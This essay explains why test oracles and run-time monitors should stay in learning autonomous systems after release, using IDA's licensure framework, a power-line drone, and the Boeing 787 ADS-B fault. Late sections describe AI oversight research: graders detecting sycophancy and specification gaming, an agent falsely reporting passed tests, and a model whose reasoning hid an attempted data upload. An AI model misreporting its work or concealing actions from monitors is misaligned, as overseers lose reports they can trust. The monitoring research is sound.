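# Keeping Test Instruments in Learning Systems After Deployment

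## Why tests before release leave gaps in systems that learn

Engineers who test a machine that makes its own decisions usually add instrumentation: sensors that record what the machine does, software that logs what goes on inside it, and programs that compare its behaviour with what it should have done. Much of this instrumentation is left out of the version released to users. There is a fair case for removing it from a machine with fixed rules, because the machine will keep behaving as it did in the tests. The case is weaker for a learning system, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Developers freeze some learning systems at release, while others keep changing in use, and tests before release leave gaps in both.

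The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the US Department of Defense, published one response to this problem in March 2016. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) described how an authority could license such machines step by step. In a companion volume of technical appendixes, Tate and colleagues suggested that developers keep as much of the test instrumentation as feasible once a learning system is released into real use.

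A drone that inspects power lines and plans its own routes would be a civilian counterpart to the reconnaissance drone in the IDA paper. Its owner would want it to be dependable, which means safe, reliable, secure and effective. How dependable it is would vary with its mission and with conditions such as wind, terrain and light.

Testing the drone requires a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether the drone's behaviour was acceptable. It might be a rule that fails every flight passing within five metres of a mast, or an experienced pilot watching the video. IDA uses "normative oracle" for an oracle that scores behaviour against a stated standard of what is desirable and makes none of the system's decisions. Scoring can be much easier than deciding. As Tate and colleagues point out, a good path through rough terrain may be hard to choose, but anyone can tell that getting stuck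 is a bad outcome. A run-time monitor also checks behaviour, but it does so while the drone is working and may trigger a response, such as an order to land, so it can be part of the drone's own control. Oracles and monitors both make mistakes, including false alarms, in which they report acceptable behaviour as unacceptable.

### More situations than anyone can test

Suppose the drone's testers describe each flight by ten conditions, such as wind speed, gustiness, angle of the sun and height of the nearest obstacle, and divide each condition into five levels. That makes 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. At ten minutes a flight, trying each combination once would take about 186 years of continuous flying, even if conditions stayed constant during each flight.

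Complex machines such as aircraft go into service without anyone having tested every case. Testers rely on shortcuts instead. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes these in a review of 240 documented testing practices. One shortcut is to sort inputs into classes that should each produce the same kind of behaviour, then test one member of each class. Another is to concentrate on the edges between classes. A third is to test the interactions among a few conditions at a time and leave out the rest. These shortcuts work only if testers can divide or bound the set of possible behaviours well enough for a sample to represent the whole.

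In conventional software, there is often good reason to trust the sample of conditions tested. If a programmer wrote one rule for all winds above ten metres a second, winds of twelve and fourteen metres a second run through the same lines of code. A trained model offers no such guarantee. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, notes that these systems derive their logic from patterns in training data and often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. The drone might avoid every mast in two hundred test flights and then misjudge one of a slightly different colour in slightly lower sun. Engineers call this fragility, meaning a sharp loss of acceptable behaviour when conditions differ modestly from those tested.

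The sorting gets harder when a system acts over many steps. Richard and colleagues imagine software that helps a military staff move units around. It proposes transferring a maintenance unit between support areas and, one hour before the main attack, reassigning the unit that screens it. A tester who sorts by type of action puts both reassignments in one class and samples one of them. If the sample is the maintenance unit, the test passes and the dangerous proposal goes unexamined. The mechanism is clear enough, but the scenario is invented, and Richard and colleagues say they infer most of the strain on test methods from the properties of the systems, not from their own experiments.

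Other people add to the number of cases to test, because drivers, pilots or opponents react to the machine, and it has to react to them in turn. Tate and colleagues conclude that this feedback rules out a test plan made entirely of controlled experiments for all but the simplest autonomous systems. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, adds that for establishing dependability "the environment might as well be an adversary", because a complex environment can deny a machine information, as a jammer would, or mislead it, as a spoofer would. Fog can hide obstacles from the drone, for example, and a reflection in a wet roof can mislead it.

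### The same input, a different answer later

In the IDA appendix on learning, Tate and colleagues accept that a system tested with its learning switched off presents the same challenges as any other complex system. Switching the learning on adds a different kind of problem, because identical inputs may lead to different outcomes if the system has changed its own internal settings in the meantime.

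Their example is an aircraft that lands itself. On one landing the brakes overheat, so the aircraft adjusts its landing parameters. Next time, with the same airspeed and sensor readings, it brakes more gently, uses more runway or approaches more slowly. This may well be an improvement, but anyone who measured its stopping distance before the change now has an outdated figure, which matters if the next runway is short.

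Learning of this kind is easy to confuse with ordinary randomness, because many systems give varying answers to the same input without learning. Repeated runs of a large language model, for example, can differ even under settings that users expect to be deterministic. A tester can measure the spread of stable variation by repeating the trial, but when the system learns between trials, the spread changes and more repetitions do not give a reliable estimate of it.

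Testing can itself change the system, because the system also learns from test inputs. In a military example from the appendix, an opponent could present harmless-looking situations while little is at stake, teach the system a habit, and exploit it later.

### Three ways for test evidence to go out of date

A frozen model can get worse after release because the world around it changes. For example, the drone may have learned to recognise steel pylons, and the power company may since have begun to put up composite poles. The old test results still accurately describe how the drone behaves around steel pylons, but it now meets them less often. Richard and colleagues list changing populations, changing environments and feedback loops as known reasons why deployed models get worse. The useful instruments for this kind of decline are those that monitor the drone's inputs and the outcomes of its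 flights.

With periodic updates, by contrast, the developer trains a new model, gives it a version number and replaces the old one on a known date. Testers therefore know when to run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. But an update can change more than it appears to. The Department of Defense's manual warns that training is partly random, so several runs on the same training inputs may yield different models. A developer who adds a few hundred pictures of composite poles and retrains the model cannot assume that the drone will still behave the same way near steel pylons.

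Some systems learn in use, so no release date marks the change. The obvious example is a model that adjusts its own parameters after each flight. A system with a permanently frozen model also learns in use if it keeps a memory and acts on it. Richard and colleagues describe a ship's surveillance system that maintains a picture of nearby traffic from one watch to the next. The relieving officer inherits the observations of earlier watches and the inferences the system drew from them, and the display does not separate the two. This stored material affects what the system does next, but it was not there during the original tests. Nobody has changed the software or the version number, so nothing in current practice prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would restore the tested configuration, but the navy would lose the continuity it wanted from the system.

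One machine, such as the drone, could combine a frozen vision model, a route planner that the maker updates every quarter and a memory of where gusts occur along each line.

Official rules now address part of this problem. The manual, in force since December 2024, extends testing into "operations and sustainment", the military phrase for the period after a system enters service. It requires testers to plan monitoring, detect drift in the incoming data promptly, and evaluate any change in effectiveness, whether caused by an intentional update or by drift. But it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, until test procedures for them mature. Tate and colleagues relate systems that adapt in use to reinforcement learning, so mature procedures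 are missing for many of the systems that go out of date without notice.

### A licence in place of a final pass

If no test campaign can settle the matter, an authority has to decide how much use to permit on the evidence it has. Tate and colleagues build their answer, evidence-based licensure, on the dependability case, a generalisation of the safety cases long used for software-controlled systems. A dependability case has a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. For the drone, a claim might be that it will not fly into obstacles, supported by a narrower claim that it can detect man-made structures in flight. The evidence can include how the developers built the system, properties they proved mathematically, and test results. The argument has to justify treating flights on a test range in June as evidence of how the drone will fly in a valley in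 November. Richard and colleagues, who adopt this structure from the IDA paper, consider the argument the weak part for AI agents, because a developer can meet every process requirement with test results that do not justify conclusions about behaviour in the field.

A licence is permission to operate on stated missions in stated conditions, granted on such evidence. The IDA paper compares it with a driver's licence. A licensing office looks at the applicant's age, a completed course, a road test and any earlier record, then permits some vehicles for some purposes. A car licence, for example, does not cover buses. The evidence has to be sufficient for the purpose, not proof beyond all doubt. The companion volume cites Maryland's rules for new drivers, who faced limits on night driving and, for the first 151 days, on young passengers. An accident or other infraction during the 18-month provisional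 period restarted that period.

The drone would be licensed in similar stages. Strong wind pushes it off its intended path and makes its estimates of its own speed less accurate, which matters little over an empty field but a great deal beside a mast. The authority would therefore license it first for light wind over flat ground, then separately for strong wind and for ground with obstacles. It would license the drone for strong wind among obstacles only after further evidence, because passing each test alone does not show that the drone can handle both conditions together. A drone that drifts three metres in strong wind can pass the wind test, and the obstacle test would not reveal the drift because it is run in calm air.

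A licence may also cover a person and a machine as a pair. Tate observes that a car's roadworthiness certificate does not clear it for off-road military operations, and that a licence to drive a car does not extend to motorcycles. He expects some autonomous systems to qualify only with particular human partners.

The comparison with drivers has a weakness, which the companion volume partly acknowledges. The rules for teenagers come from long observation of many teenagers, and an examiner can rely on a short road test because people who handle a junction properly tend to have many other abilities in common. Developers have no comparable experience with a new kind of drone, and its competence in one task may be a poor guide to its competence in the next. The developers of each type of system would have to work out their own checkpoints, and Tate and colleagues list this as an unsolved research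 problem.

Tate and colleagues argue that there may in practice be no "end of test phase", particularly for systems that learn, partly because a licence that starts narrow and widens needs evidence from real use. Field data would support wider licences, including those for units still in the factory, and new test results would bear on units already in service. A learning system would also need re-licensing as its behaviour changes, and a growing mismatch between its decisions and the standard could trigger a recall. Ten years later, Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, calling the decision to field an agent "a continuing act". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes testing after acceptance among its methods.

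### The proposal to keep the instruments

In one sentence of Appendix D in the companion volume, Tate and colleagues suggest fielding a learning system with its normative oracles still attached, or with as many of them "as is feasible". Their purposes are to gather further evidence of dependability in a broader range of mission contexts and to diagnose fragility that nobody anticipated.

Tate and colleagues argue that a graceful response to unexpected circumstances is much stronger evidence of dependability than success in a planned mission. Testers can stage only the surprises they think of, and others arise in real use. Without an oracle on board, or at least a good recording, nobody learns that a drone met a violent gust beside a pylon and recovered. With these instruments in place, that flight can count towards the drone's licence to fly in strong wind among obstacles.

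Diagnosis starts from a failure, such as a drone clipping a mast in conditions only a little rougher than those of its tests. The wreck may not show whether the camera missed the mast, the planner misjudged the clearance, or the drone misread its own speed in the wind, and each fault needs a different repair. Records of the drone's internal states can distinguish these faults if the recorder was left in after testing.

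The IDA paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment. Tate and colleagues did not field drones with and without oracles to compare them, and did not measure the evidence gained or the failures explained. They say that existing methods were insufficient to support fielding autonomous systems that learn, and that their own scheme needed more detailed work before it could be used. The argument for retention therefore rests on reasoning, and depends heavily on the word "feasible". The same appendix describes low-level test instruments that check a system in ways that often could not continue in operation. It also allows developers to remove an instrument once they have made the case for dependable performance against its oracle, though that case may no longer hold if the drone keeps learning.

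## The parts of a test oracle and which can stay in the fielded system

Tate and colleagues divide a normative oracle into three parts: a standard of desirable and undesirable behaviour, a method for comparing what the system did with that standard, and a way of expressing the result. They nickname these the answer key, the grader and the score. The oracle also needs measurements of what the system did, and a description of the situation and the mission. Whether an oracle can stay on a drone after release often depends more on those inputs than on the three parts.

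### One flight, from measurement to score

The power-line drone must stay at least five metres from any mast. The answer key for this rule is the five-metre figure plus a surveyed map of the masts. Suppose the drone flies past a mast at eight metres a second and records its position five times a second. The grader calculates the distance from each recorded position to the mast and subtracts five metres from the smallest, which is 6.2 metres. The score is the resulting margin of 1.2 metres, or simply a pass.

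That pass is less certain than it looks. The readings are 1.6 metres apart, so the drone may have been closest to the mast between two of them. On a straight path, the nearest reading was at most 0.8 metres from the closest point, so by Pythagoras the drone could have come only slightly closer, to √(6.2² − 0.8²), or about 6.15 metres. Error in the position readings matters much more. If the satellite receiver can be wrong by 1.5 metres, the drone may have passed the mast at about 4.65 metres and broken the rule. A careful grader would pass readings above 6.5 metres, fail those below 3.5 and mark everything between as undecided, including this flight.

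On a test range, a ground tracking station could check whether the drone stayed at least five metres from the mast. In the field, there may be only the drone's own estimate of its position. If that estimate places the drone two metres further from the mast than it really is, the drone will fly too close and still log a safe distance. The five-metre rule, the map and a few lines of code are easy to put into service, but the independent measurement is usually available only at the range.

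The answer key can also be wrong. If the power company moves a mast and nobody corrects the map, the oracle will pass a near miss. Tate and colleagues include oracles among the things developers must test. An oracle without the mission order would raise false alarms. When an operator sends the drone within three metres of a mast to photograph a cracked insulator, the flight is correct, but an oracle that applies the patrol rule will flag it as an error.

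Some scores are pass or fail and others are graded. In the companion volume's appendix on requirements, Tate and colleagues treat a delivery drone's arrival as pass or fail and its punctuality as graded. Graded scores are more useful in the field, because a margin that shrinks from four metres to one over fifty flights gives a warning while every flight still passes. The main paper similarly notes that even a small divergence from the standard in a test can help with diagnosis after the system has passed.

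Tate and colleagues expect software to run many oracles, but they allow for some with a human in the loop and others that consist entirely of expert opinion.

### From voltages to missions

An oracle can apply to anything from one circuit to a whole mission. The level at which it applies affects who can write the standard and whether the oracle can stay in the fielded system.

At the lowest level, oracles check quantities such as voltages, variable values and instrument readings. The engineers who designed the part write the standard, since they know what range the circuit should stay within. Tate and colleagues observe that these oracles reflect the engineers' beliefs about why the design works. A voltage within its limits therefore shows that the circuit behaves as its designers expected, but those expectations may be wrong.

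To build a low-level oracle for the drone, a technician might attach a probe to a motor's supply line and write a program that compares each reading with the limits. Such a probe often could not keep running in service. It may need a cable to a recorder on the ground or take up the space meant for the camera, and it may disturb the circuit it measures. Other low-level checks can stay quite easily because the machine already has the reading. The sample requirements in the companion volume include a tyre pressure of 50 to 60 pounds per square inch for a driverless lorry, and ordinary vehicles already carry sensors for that. The drone's flight software already reads the battery voltage in order to fly, so that oracle needs only a limit and a log.

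The highest level concerns the mission, such as whether the drone landed safely and photographed every mast. Owners, users and lawmakers supply these standards, which do not depend on the design, so the same oracle can score next year's model or a competitor's. Tate and colleagues consider high-level oracles generally straightforward to write, and give obeying traffic laws as an example for a driverless car. Their sample table for the lorry suggests that this is optimistic. It turns "stops at red lights" into a measurable distance, with the number of metres left open, but leaves the space beside "follows local traffic laws" blank. The table is only a partial illustration, so the blank may mean little, but a lawyer and a programmer would need some time to fill it.

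High-level oracles are the easiest to keep in service. Without any extra hardware, the drone's owner will know whether it came back and whether the photographs are usable. But each flight gives little information. Three hundred completed missions all count as passes, and none of them shows which part of the drone came closest to failing.

Oracles between these levels check whether a subsystem behaves sensibly. Tate and colleagues expect them to be the hardest to build and the most useful as evidence for a licence. In their example, a driverless car might wait too long at a green light, choose routes with too many left turns at busy times, or brake in a way that makes passengers uncomfortable. The car can drive badly even when it reaches its destination and every component stays within its limits. No single sensor can detect bad driving, so the oracle has to assess behaviour over a longer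 stretch of the journey, sometimes using a person's judgement.

The drone could have a similar fault, such as hovering for twenty seconds before each mast while the planner recalculates its route. Every voltage would be normal and every mission would end with a full set of photographs. But on a line of forty masts, the hovering would use more than thirteen minutes of battery time, which the drone may need if the wind rises on the way home. Developers could write an oracle that limits the hover, but someone has to choose the limit. Five seconds might be generous over an open field and too short beside a road, where the drone should wait for traffic to clear. Experienced pilots would probably have to help set the limit.

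Tate and colleagues say that designers will need to think in unfamiliar ways to write oracles at this level. In 2016, by their account, most development programmes had neither formal standards for sensible behaviour nor instruments to observe it. This is a practical problem for the proposal to keep oracles after release, because developers who want evidence of such behaviour in the field would have to start building the oracles well before release.

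Whether a mid-level oracle can stay in the fielded system depends largely on its grader. The hover check needs only times and positions, so every drone could run it. Judging whether a low pass over a house would alarm the people inside requires a person, who cannot watch every flight but could review a sample of the recordings. Tate and colleagues accept that some oracles will always depend on expert observation. They also warn that developers may be unable to automate an oracle's criteria in real time, or to fit the automated oracle within a machine's size, weight and power limits.

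That warning applies to checks that must trigger a response during the flight. An oracle that gathers evidence can work more slowly, because the drone can record the flight and a computer on the ground or a pilot can score it the next day. Scoring after the flight makes it feasible to keep more oracles, although the recordings take up storage.

### When to remove an instrument

Tate and colleagues' removal rule applies to low-level oracles and requires a case for dependable performance before the oracle is removed. They think the best current test practice is almost good enough for these oracles, but they add a record over time. For the drone, that might mean recording motor voltages for months in heat, in cold and under heavy load, then writing an argument that the voltage will stay within its limits in service, all before the technician removes the probe.

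The rule allows developers to remove an instrument in some cases but does not require them to. They can also revise the decision later, because the argument for removal covers only a particular design in particular conditions. Tate and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that a design change can invalidate the arguments behind an existing certification. If the drone's maker switches to a cheaper battery, the voltage record is no longer enough to justify leaving the probe off, and the probe should go back on. Refitting it is easy on a test drone in a workshop but much harder on a thousand sealed drones that customers already have.

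Removing one oracle can also weaken the evidence from another. Tate and colleagues count a successful repair as evidence of dependability when the fault disappears and no other oracle starts to report a new one. Suppose the maker fixes the long hover by giving the planner more computing time, which leaves too little for the program that estimates wind speed. If the developers have already removed the oracle for the wind estimate, they will miss the new fault and count the repair as successful.

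Programmers have had a similar argument for decades over assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true at that point, such as that a variable lies within certain bounds. The computer tests each assertion as the program runs and stops the program if the assertion is false, so that the programmer can investigate. Many programmers switch assertions off in the version they release. Tate and colleagues compare their low-level oracles to assertions.

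Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, objected to this practice in *Hints on Programming Language Design* (1973), comparing it to wearing a lifejacket for sailing lessons on dry land and taking it off at sea. One blogger's notes on the paper, *hints on programming language design by car hoare quick summary*, give the underlying principle that nobody should have to remove such protections when a program goes into production.

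Hoare's team had built a commercial system for the programming language Algol that checked every use of an array, which is a numbered list of values. Without a check, a program that asks for item 101 in a list of 100 may read or overwrite unrelated data. In his 1980 Turing Award lecture, Hoare recalled asking customers whether they wanted an option to switch off the checks to make production runs more efficient. They unanimously urged him not to provide one. According to his 2003 retrospective, *Assertions*, programs with the checks never ran wild, and debugging was relatively simple because a programmer could work out what a program would do from its text alone.

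This is one supplier's recollection of his own customers, so it is weak evidence about programmers in general. But these customers knew how often the checks failed in production, because they had been running with the checks on. Customers who had switched them off would have noticed the gain in speed and known much less about the errors they were missing. Similarly, if a developer removes an instrument before learning how often it would report a fault in the field, the removal will look like a good decision because the benefit is easier to see than the missed faults.

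Hoare gave his customers speed as the reason for removal, but safety can also be a reason, which his lifejacket comparison misses. Stopping the program at a false assertion is convenient in a workshop. If the drone's flight software stops above a road because one variable is slightly out of bounds, stopping may do more harm than continuing would have. Hoare's comparison works well for a check that records a fault, but less well for one that halts the machine. A developer can keep the check and change the response, so that the drone logs the fault and flies on, or lands in the nearest clear field.

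In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Hoare listed defensive programming among the methods engineers had used to make software reliable, along with removing errors from products already in widespread use. Someone has to learn of an error before it can be removed, and a check that still runs after release is one way to find errors.

### When an oracle becomes part of the machine

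A check that changes what the machine does is no longer only an instrument. Tate and colleagues say this happens naturally during development, when engineers find an oracle's evaluation useful and build it into the system as part of a loop that detects and corrects problems. Tate and colleagues then stop calling it an oracle, because it has become a run-time monitor or part of the control process.

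Suppose the drone's maker absorbs the mast-clearance oracle into its controls, so that the drone climbs whenever its measured distance falls below 6.5 metres. This is probably a good safety feature, but it changes what the clearance record means. A shrinking margin used to show that the planner was misjudging masts. Now the drone climbs away each time, so the record looks good even if the planner is getting worse. Climbing can also be dangerous, since there may be a cable overhead.

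The new loop therefore needs its own standard and external oracle. The oracle might count the climbs on each flight, measure how long the drone takes to return to its route, and check the space above it. Tate and colleagues require developers to set that standard and devise new instruments for the loop. The companion volume's appendix on formal methods applies the same reasoning to monitors that switch a system to a safer alternative. Developers have to verify the monitoring and switching logic by other means.

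Tate and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Boeing 787. The airliner uses a system called ADS-B to broadcast its position to air traffic controllers and other aircraft. In their account, an oracle checked whether the boundaries of the transponder's data packets were correctly aligned, and developers absorbed it into a routine for handling misaligned packets. Nobody specified how the routine should behave or monitored it in testing, so the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

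Other accounts confirm that something went wrong with the packets. In December 2015 the aviation news site FlightGlobal reported that Canadian controllers had noticed the fault on 1 July 2014, when a 787 appeared to stray as much as 38 nautical miles (70 kilometres) from its planned track. The pilots replied that their instruments showed them on course. The aircraft then jumped back to its route on the controllers' screens. Australian controllers saw something similar about four months later, and the two countries investigated separately until their agencies compared findings at a meeting in December.

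Boeing traced the fault to cases in which latitude and longitude reached the transponder in separate packets. According to a working group of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, quoted in Runway Girl Network's *Why Boeing 787s are appearing to lose their way*, the transponder did not process the split position and instead extrapolated at constant heading and speed until both values arrived in one packet again. If the aircraft turned in the meantime, the transponder kept broadcasting positions along the old heading and labelling them as highly reliable.

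Extrapolating across a short gap is a reasonable fallback, but here it could continue while the aircraft's real and broadcast positions moved miles apart. A small external oracle might have caught this in testing, with a clock to measure the time since the last fresh position and a counter to record each extrapolation. According to Tate and colleagues, the developers lacked both pieces of information.

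The absorbed oracle is harder to confirm. Neither news report mentions engineers moving a test oracle into the transponder's software, and Tate and colleagues cite no source for their version. The closest support is *Boeing 787 position flaw*, a post to a system safety mailing list in which Peter Ladkin (2015), a professor at the University of Bielefeld, passed on a comment from a contact at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The contact said the technical standard for ADS-B specified what to do when position data were missing but was much less specific about erroneous data. Ladkin suspected a gap in the requirements, which would fit the claim that nobody had set a standard for the routine, but he called this a guess.

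A few weeks later, Ladkin (2016) summarised an April 2015 presentation in a second post, *Boeing 787 position flaw*. According to the presentation, the fault affected 15 flights on seven aircraft and came from how the surveillance system and the satellite position data were integrated. Such a fault could occur without an absorbed oracle. The 787 is therefore a well-documented example of a fallback that ran unnoticed, but only Tate and colleagues' account makes it an example of an absorbed oracle. None of these accounts describes the transponder as a learning system.

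Boeing said there was no safety concern because controllers had radar and other sources of position. But the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later warned that incorrect position and altitude data could lead to mid-air collisions, and gave airlines twelve months to install new software where their aircraft needed it. ICAO's *ADS-B Implementation and Operations Guidance Document* (2022) lists that directive as the remedy for two 787 faults: the split packets and a timing problem that kept packets from reaching the transponder. It also reports the same software defect in another transponder that shared code with the 787's.

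The guidance describes an oracle that can stay in service permanently because it is not on the aircraft. Where there is radar coverage, ICAO suggests that authorities compare each aircraft's broadcast position with its radar position and flag the aircraft if the two differ by more than one nautical mile in over 5 per cent of its updates while the broadcast indicates good quality. The radar position and the one-mile limit form the answer key, the grader measures the distance between the two positions, and the score is the percentage of bad updates. The aircraft carries no extra equipment, and the measurement does not rely on the transponder under suspicion. However, ICAO notes that a mismatch may be caused by a badly calibrated radar instead of a faulty aircraft.

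The 5 per cent threshold is meant to exclude aircraft with only occasional problems, but it could also exclude some whose problems are serious. Suppose a 787 flying at 480 knots makes a 30-degree turn while its transponder extrapolates straight ahead. After about nine minutes, the broadcast position would be 38 nautical miles from the real aircraft. If the fault then cleared and radar covered the flight for four hours, fewer than 4 per cent of the updates would be wrong and the aircraft would pass. ICAO advises authorities to keep these thresholds adjustable.

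## Judging behaviour in the field without a known right answer

Radar gives controllers a separate measurement of each 787's position, so a simple program can check the positions the aircraft broadcasts. Few other behaviours can be checked this way. On a test range, engineers know which insulators they cracked before the flight and can compare the power-line drone's reports with their list. When the drone inspects a working line, it reports "no crack" four hundred times, and nobody knows how many of those reports are right.

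*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry publications, notes that correct answers, which engineers call labels, are often unavailable while a model is in use. Developers therefore rely on substitutes. Some still judge the behaviour. A program can check it for contradictions, a person can review it, or the owner can wait to see the outcome. Others judge only the situation, for example by checking whether a drone's photograph resembles those it was trained on. These are easier to automate, but the drone may misread a familiar photograph or read an unusual one correctly.

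### Contradictions in the output

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applies program assertions to trained models. A model assertion is a short program that reads a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, with zero meaning it found no problem. It works without the right answer because it checks a rule that right answers would rarely break.

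The rules came from errors that users had already noticed. An object detector trained on still photographs would lose a car for one frame of a video and find it again in the next. Real cars do not do that, so one assertion fires when an object disappears and reappears too quickly. Another fires when three vehicles overlap heavily in the image. For driverless cars, an assertion projects the objects found by a laser scanner onto the camera image and fires if the camera model detects nothing in the same place. For heart recordings, another assertion fires if the diagnosis changes to a different rhythm and back within 30 seconds, because cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation.

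Each assertion took no more than 60 lines of code. To measure each assertion's precision, the share of its flags that are right, Kang and colleagues picked 50 flagged cases at random and checked them by hand. The model had made an error in 88 per cent of the cases where an object appeared too briefly, 96 per cent of those where it flickered and 98 per cent of those where laser and camera disagreed. For the other three assertions, the figure was 100 per cent. The model made some of the video errors with very high confidence, up to the 94th percentile of all detections, so a monitor that looks for low confidence would have missed them.

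These figures are impressive for so little code, but they cover only flagged cases. If a detector misses a parked lorry in every frame, its output doesn't flicker, so the error is not flagged and won't appear in a sample of flags. The people who supplied the study's television news footage also already knew it was problematic, which makes any flag more likely to be right.

The drone could use similar checks. A mast that is visible in one frame should still be visible a fifth of a second later, and the camera and a laser rangefinder should agree about it. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the check does not show which. If both miss the mast in fog, the check still passes. The flicker check also needs a high enough frame rate. Kang and colleagues could not use it on their driving data, which had only two frames a second.

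They also used the assertions to correct outputs automatically and retrained the models on the corrections. The video detector's score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels. A developer who does this should expect the flicker count to become weaker evidence, as happens with an absorbed oracle.

Later work has kept the approach and tried to generalise it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied runway detection for landing aircraft in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They count consistency checks among four families of methods for catching model errors, and note that these checks tend to be specific to one application and need an expert to write them. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) uses a broader rule, that a model should treat similar inputs similarly. Its tool, Clemont,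 checks this as a mathematical condition, so every violation it reports is real and only their frequency is left to measure. For the drone's owner, a violation would mean that two almost identical photographs of an insulator got different answers. Someone would still have to find out which answer is wrong, and the check would miss an error if both photographs got the same wrong answer.

### Waiting for the outcome

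A pilot can score some decisions in hindsight. If the drone carried on in a rising wind and landed with 2 per cent of its battery left, the pilot can mark that decision as poor the next day. To do this, the pilot needs a record of what the drone decided, the information it had at the time, and the eventual result. But results also depend on luck. A drone that flies too close to a mast on a still day gets home safely, so the result doesn't show that the decision was bad.

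Hindsight also shows only the outcome of the option the machine took. When a monitor orders the drone to land, nobody sees whether the flight would have failed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, avoided this problem in simulation. They saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm at regular points during each attempt at a task. They then restored saved states 128,340 times to try alternatives, either letting the arm carry on or running a scripted recovery movement first.

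In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 contained a saved point from which continuing would probably have succeeded. With the recovery movement as a second option, the number rose to 34. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends partly on what the machine can do in response. Field records alone cannot show whether an alarm came in time, because the drone's owner cannot recreate the same wind to test other responses.

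Other answers arrive late, and often only for some of the cases. Suppose the drone photographs 1,000 insulators and reports 30 as cracked. Six weeks later a crew climbs to those 30 and finds that 24 are cracked, so 80 per cent of the reports were right. If the crew also checks a random 97 of the remaining 970 and finds one cracked, the best estimate is that the drone missed about ten and so detected 24 out of 34, or 71 per cent. This estimate is very rough because it relies on a single missed crack, but without the extra climbs the owner could not estimate how many cracks the drone missed.

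Because of the delay, a fault affects six weeks of flights before the first label reveals it. By then the maker may have updated the model, so the log has to record which version produced each answer. Otherwise, the labels may count against the wrong version.

### People and language models as graders

Reviewing a sample of recordings gives an answer sooner. Reviewers need a written standard, enough of the recording to apply it, and a way to settle disagreements. In *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), three people looked at the plotted path of each simulated drone flight and marked it safe or unsafe, with the majority deciding. They also marked whether the drone flew smoothly or hesitated. The reviewers disagreed on 10.5 per cent of flights in one set, which had many borderline cases, and on 6.5 per cent in another. Human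 judgement is usually the best reference available for behaviour like this, but a monitor whose result differs from the reviewers' verdict on a borderline flight is not necessarily wrong.

Random samples work well for common faults but can miss rare ones. If one flight in a hundred is bad, a random sample of 100 flights has a 37 per cent chance of containing no bad flights. Reviewing only flights flagged by a monitor will turn up more faults, but it cannot show what the monitor missed. A team with time to review 100 flights might choose half from the flagged flights and half at random, and count the faults in each group separately.

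A language model can grade every record instead of a sample, which makes it attractive for systems that produce text or carry out office tasks. It needs the same written standard and a transcript. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests whether such graders can identify misbehaviour. Its cases cover safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, in which a system meets the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. A grader's miss rate is the share of bad answers it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable answers it flags. Both are necessary, because a grader that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. Somebody must establish which answers were bad before either rate can be calculated, so an automatic grader still depends on labelled cases. It may also share the errors of the model it grades, particularly if the two had similar training.

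A grader needs evidence beyond the system's own account of its work. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, imagine an agent that runs software tests and reports that they all passed, while the log records a failure. The log shows that the report is false, but not whether the agent misread the result or noticed the failure and misreported it. To tell which happened, Xiao and colleagues would compare the report with the reasoning text the model produced just before it, and return "inconclusive" if that text is missing or insufficient.

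Reasoning text also has limits as evidence. Xiao and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Cohere in which a model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload data to an outside address, although its reasoning described answering without any tools. A grader that read only the reasoning would have missed the attempt. They also advise developers against training directly on the text the grader reads, because this may produce models whose reasoning is harder to follow. Their paper is a proposal and contains no measurements of how often such a grader would be right.

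### Monitors that judge the situation

A drone can also compare its circumstances with those it was built for, without judging its behaviour. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of check and built one of each for runway detection. An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the limits its designers set, such as no more than three nautical miles from the runway. A training-data monitor measures four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and flags values that were extreme in the training data. A model-scope monitor checks the detector's internal values and flags combinations unlike those that accompanied correct detections.

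Each monitor can detect problems that the others miss. Fog does not change the aircraft's position, so a monitor that checks only position cannot detect it, while one that examines the image might. Training data can also fall outside the designers' limits. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 images in Dario and colleagues' initial training set fell within the position limits, so they removed the rest before training the detector.

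Uncertainty monitors use the model's confidence, or run several models and measure how much their answers differ. They need little extra equipment and can detect when a model is uncertain between answers, but they miss confident mistakes like those Kang's assertions found.

Distance monitors measure how far a new input lies from the training data, and someone has to decide how far is too far. One way to do this is with a conformal p-value. Suppose the drone's maker sets aside 199 photographs from ordinary flights and keeps them out of training. A program calculates how far each one lies from its nearest neighbour in the training set. These are the calibration scores. A photograph from today's flight then scores 8.4, and three of the 199 calibration scores are 8.4 or higher. The p-value is the share of scores at least as extreme as the new one, counting the new photograph itself:

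p = (3 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 0.02

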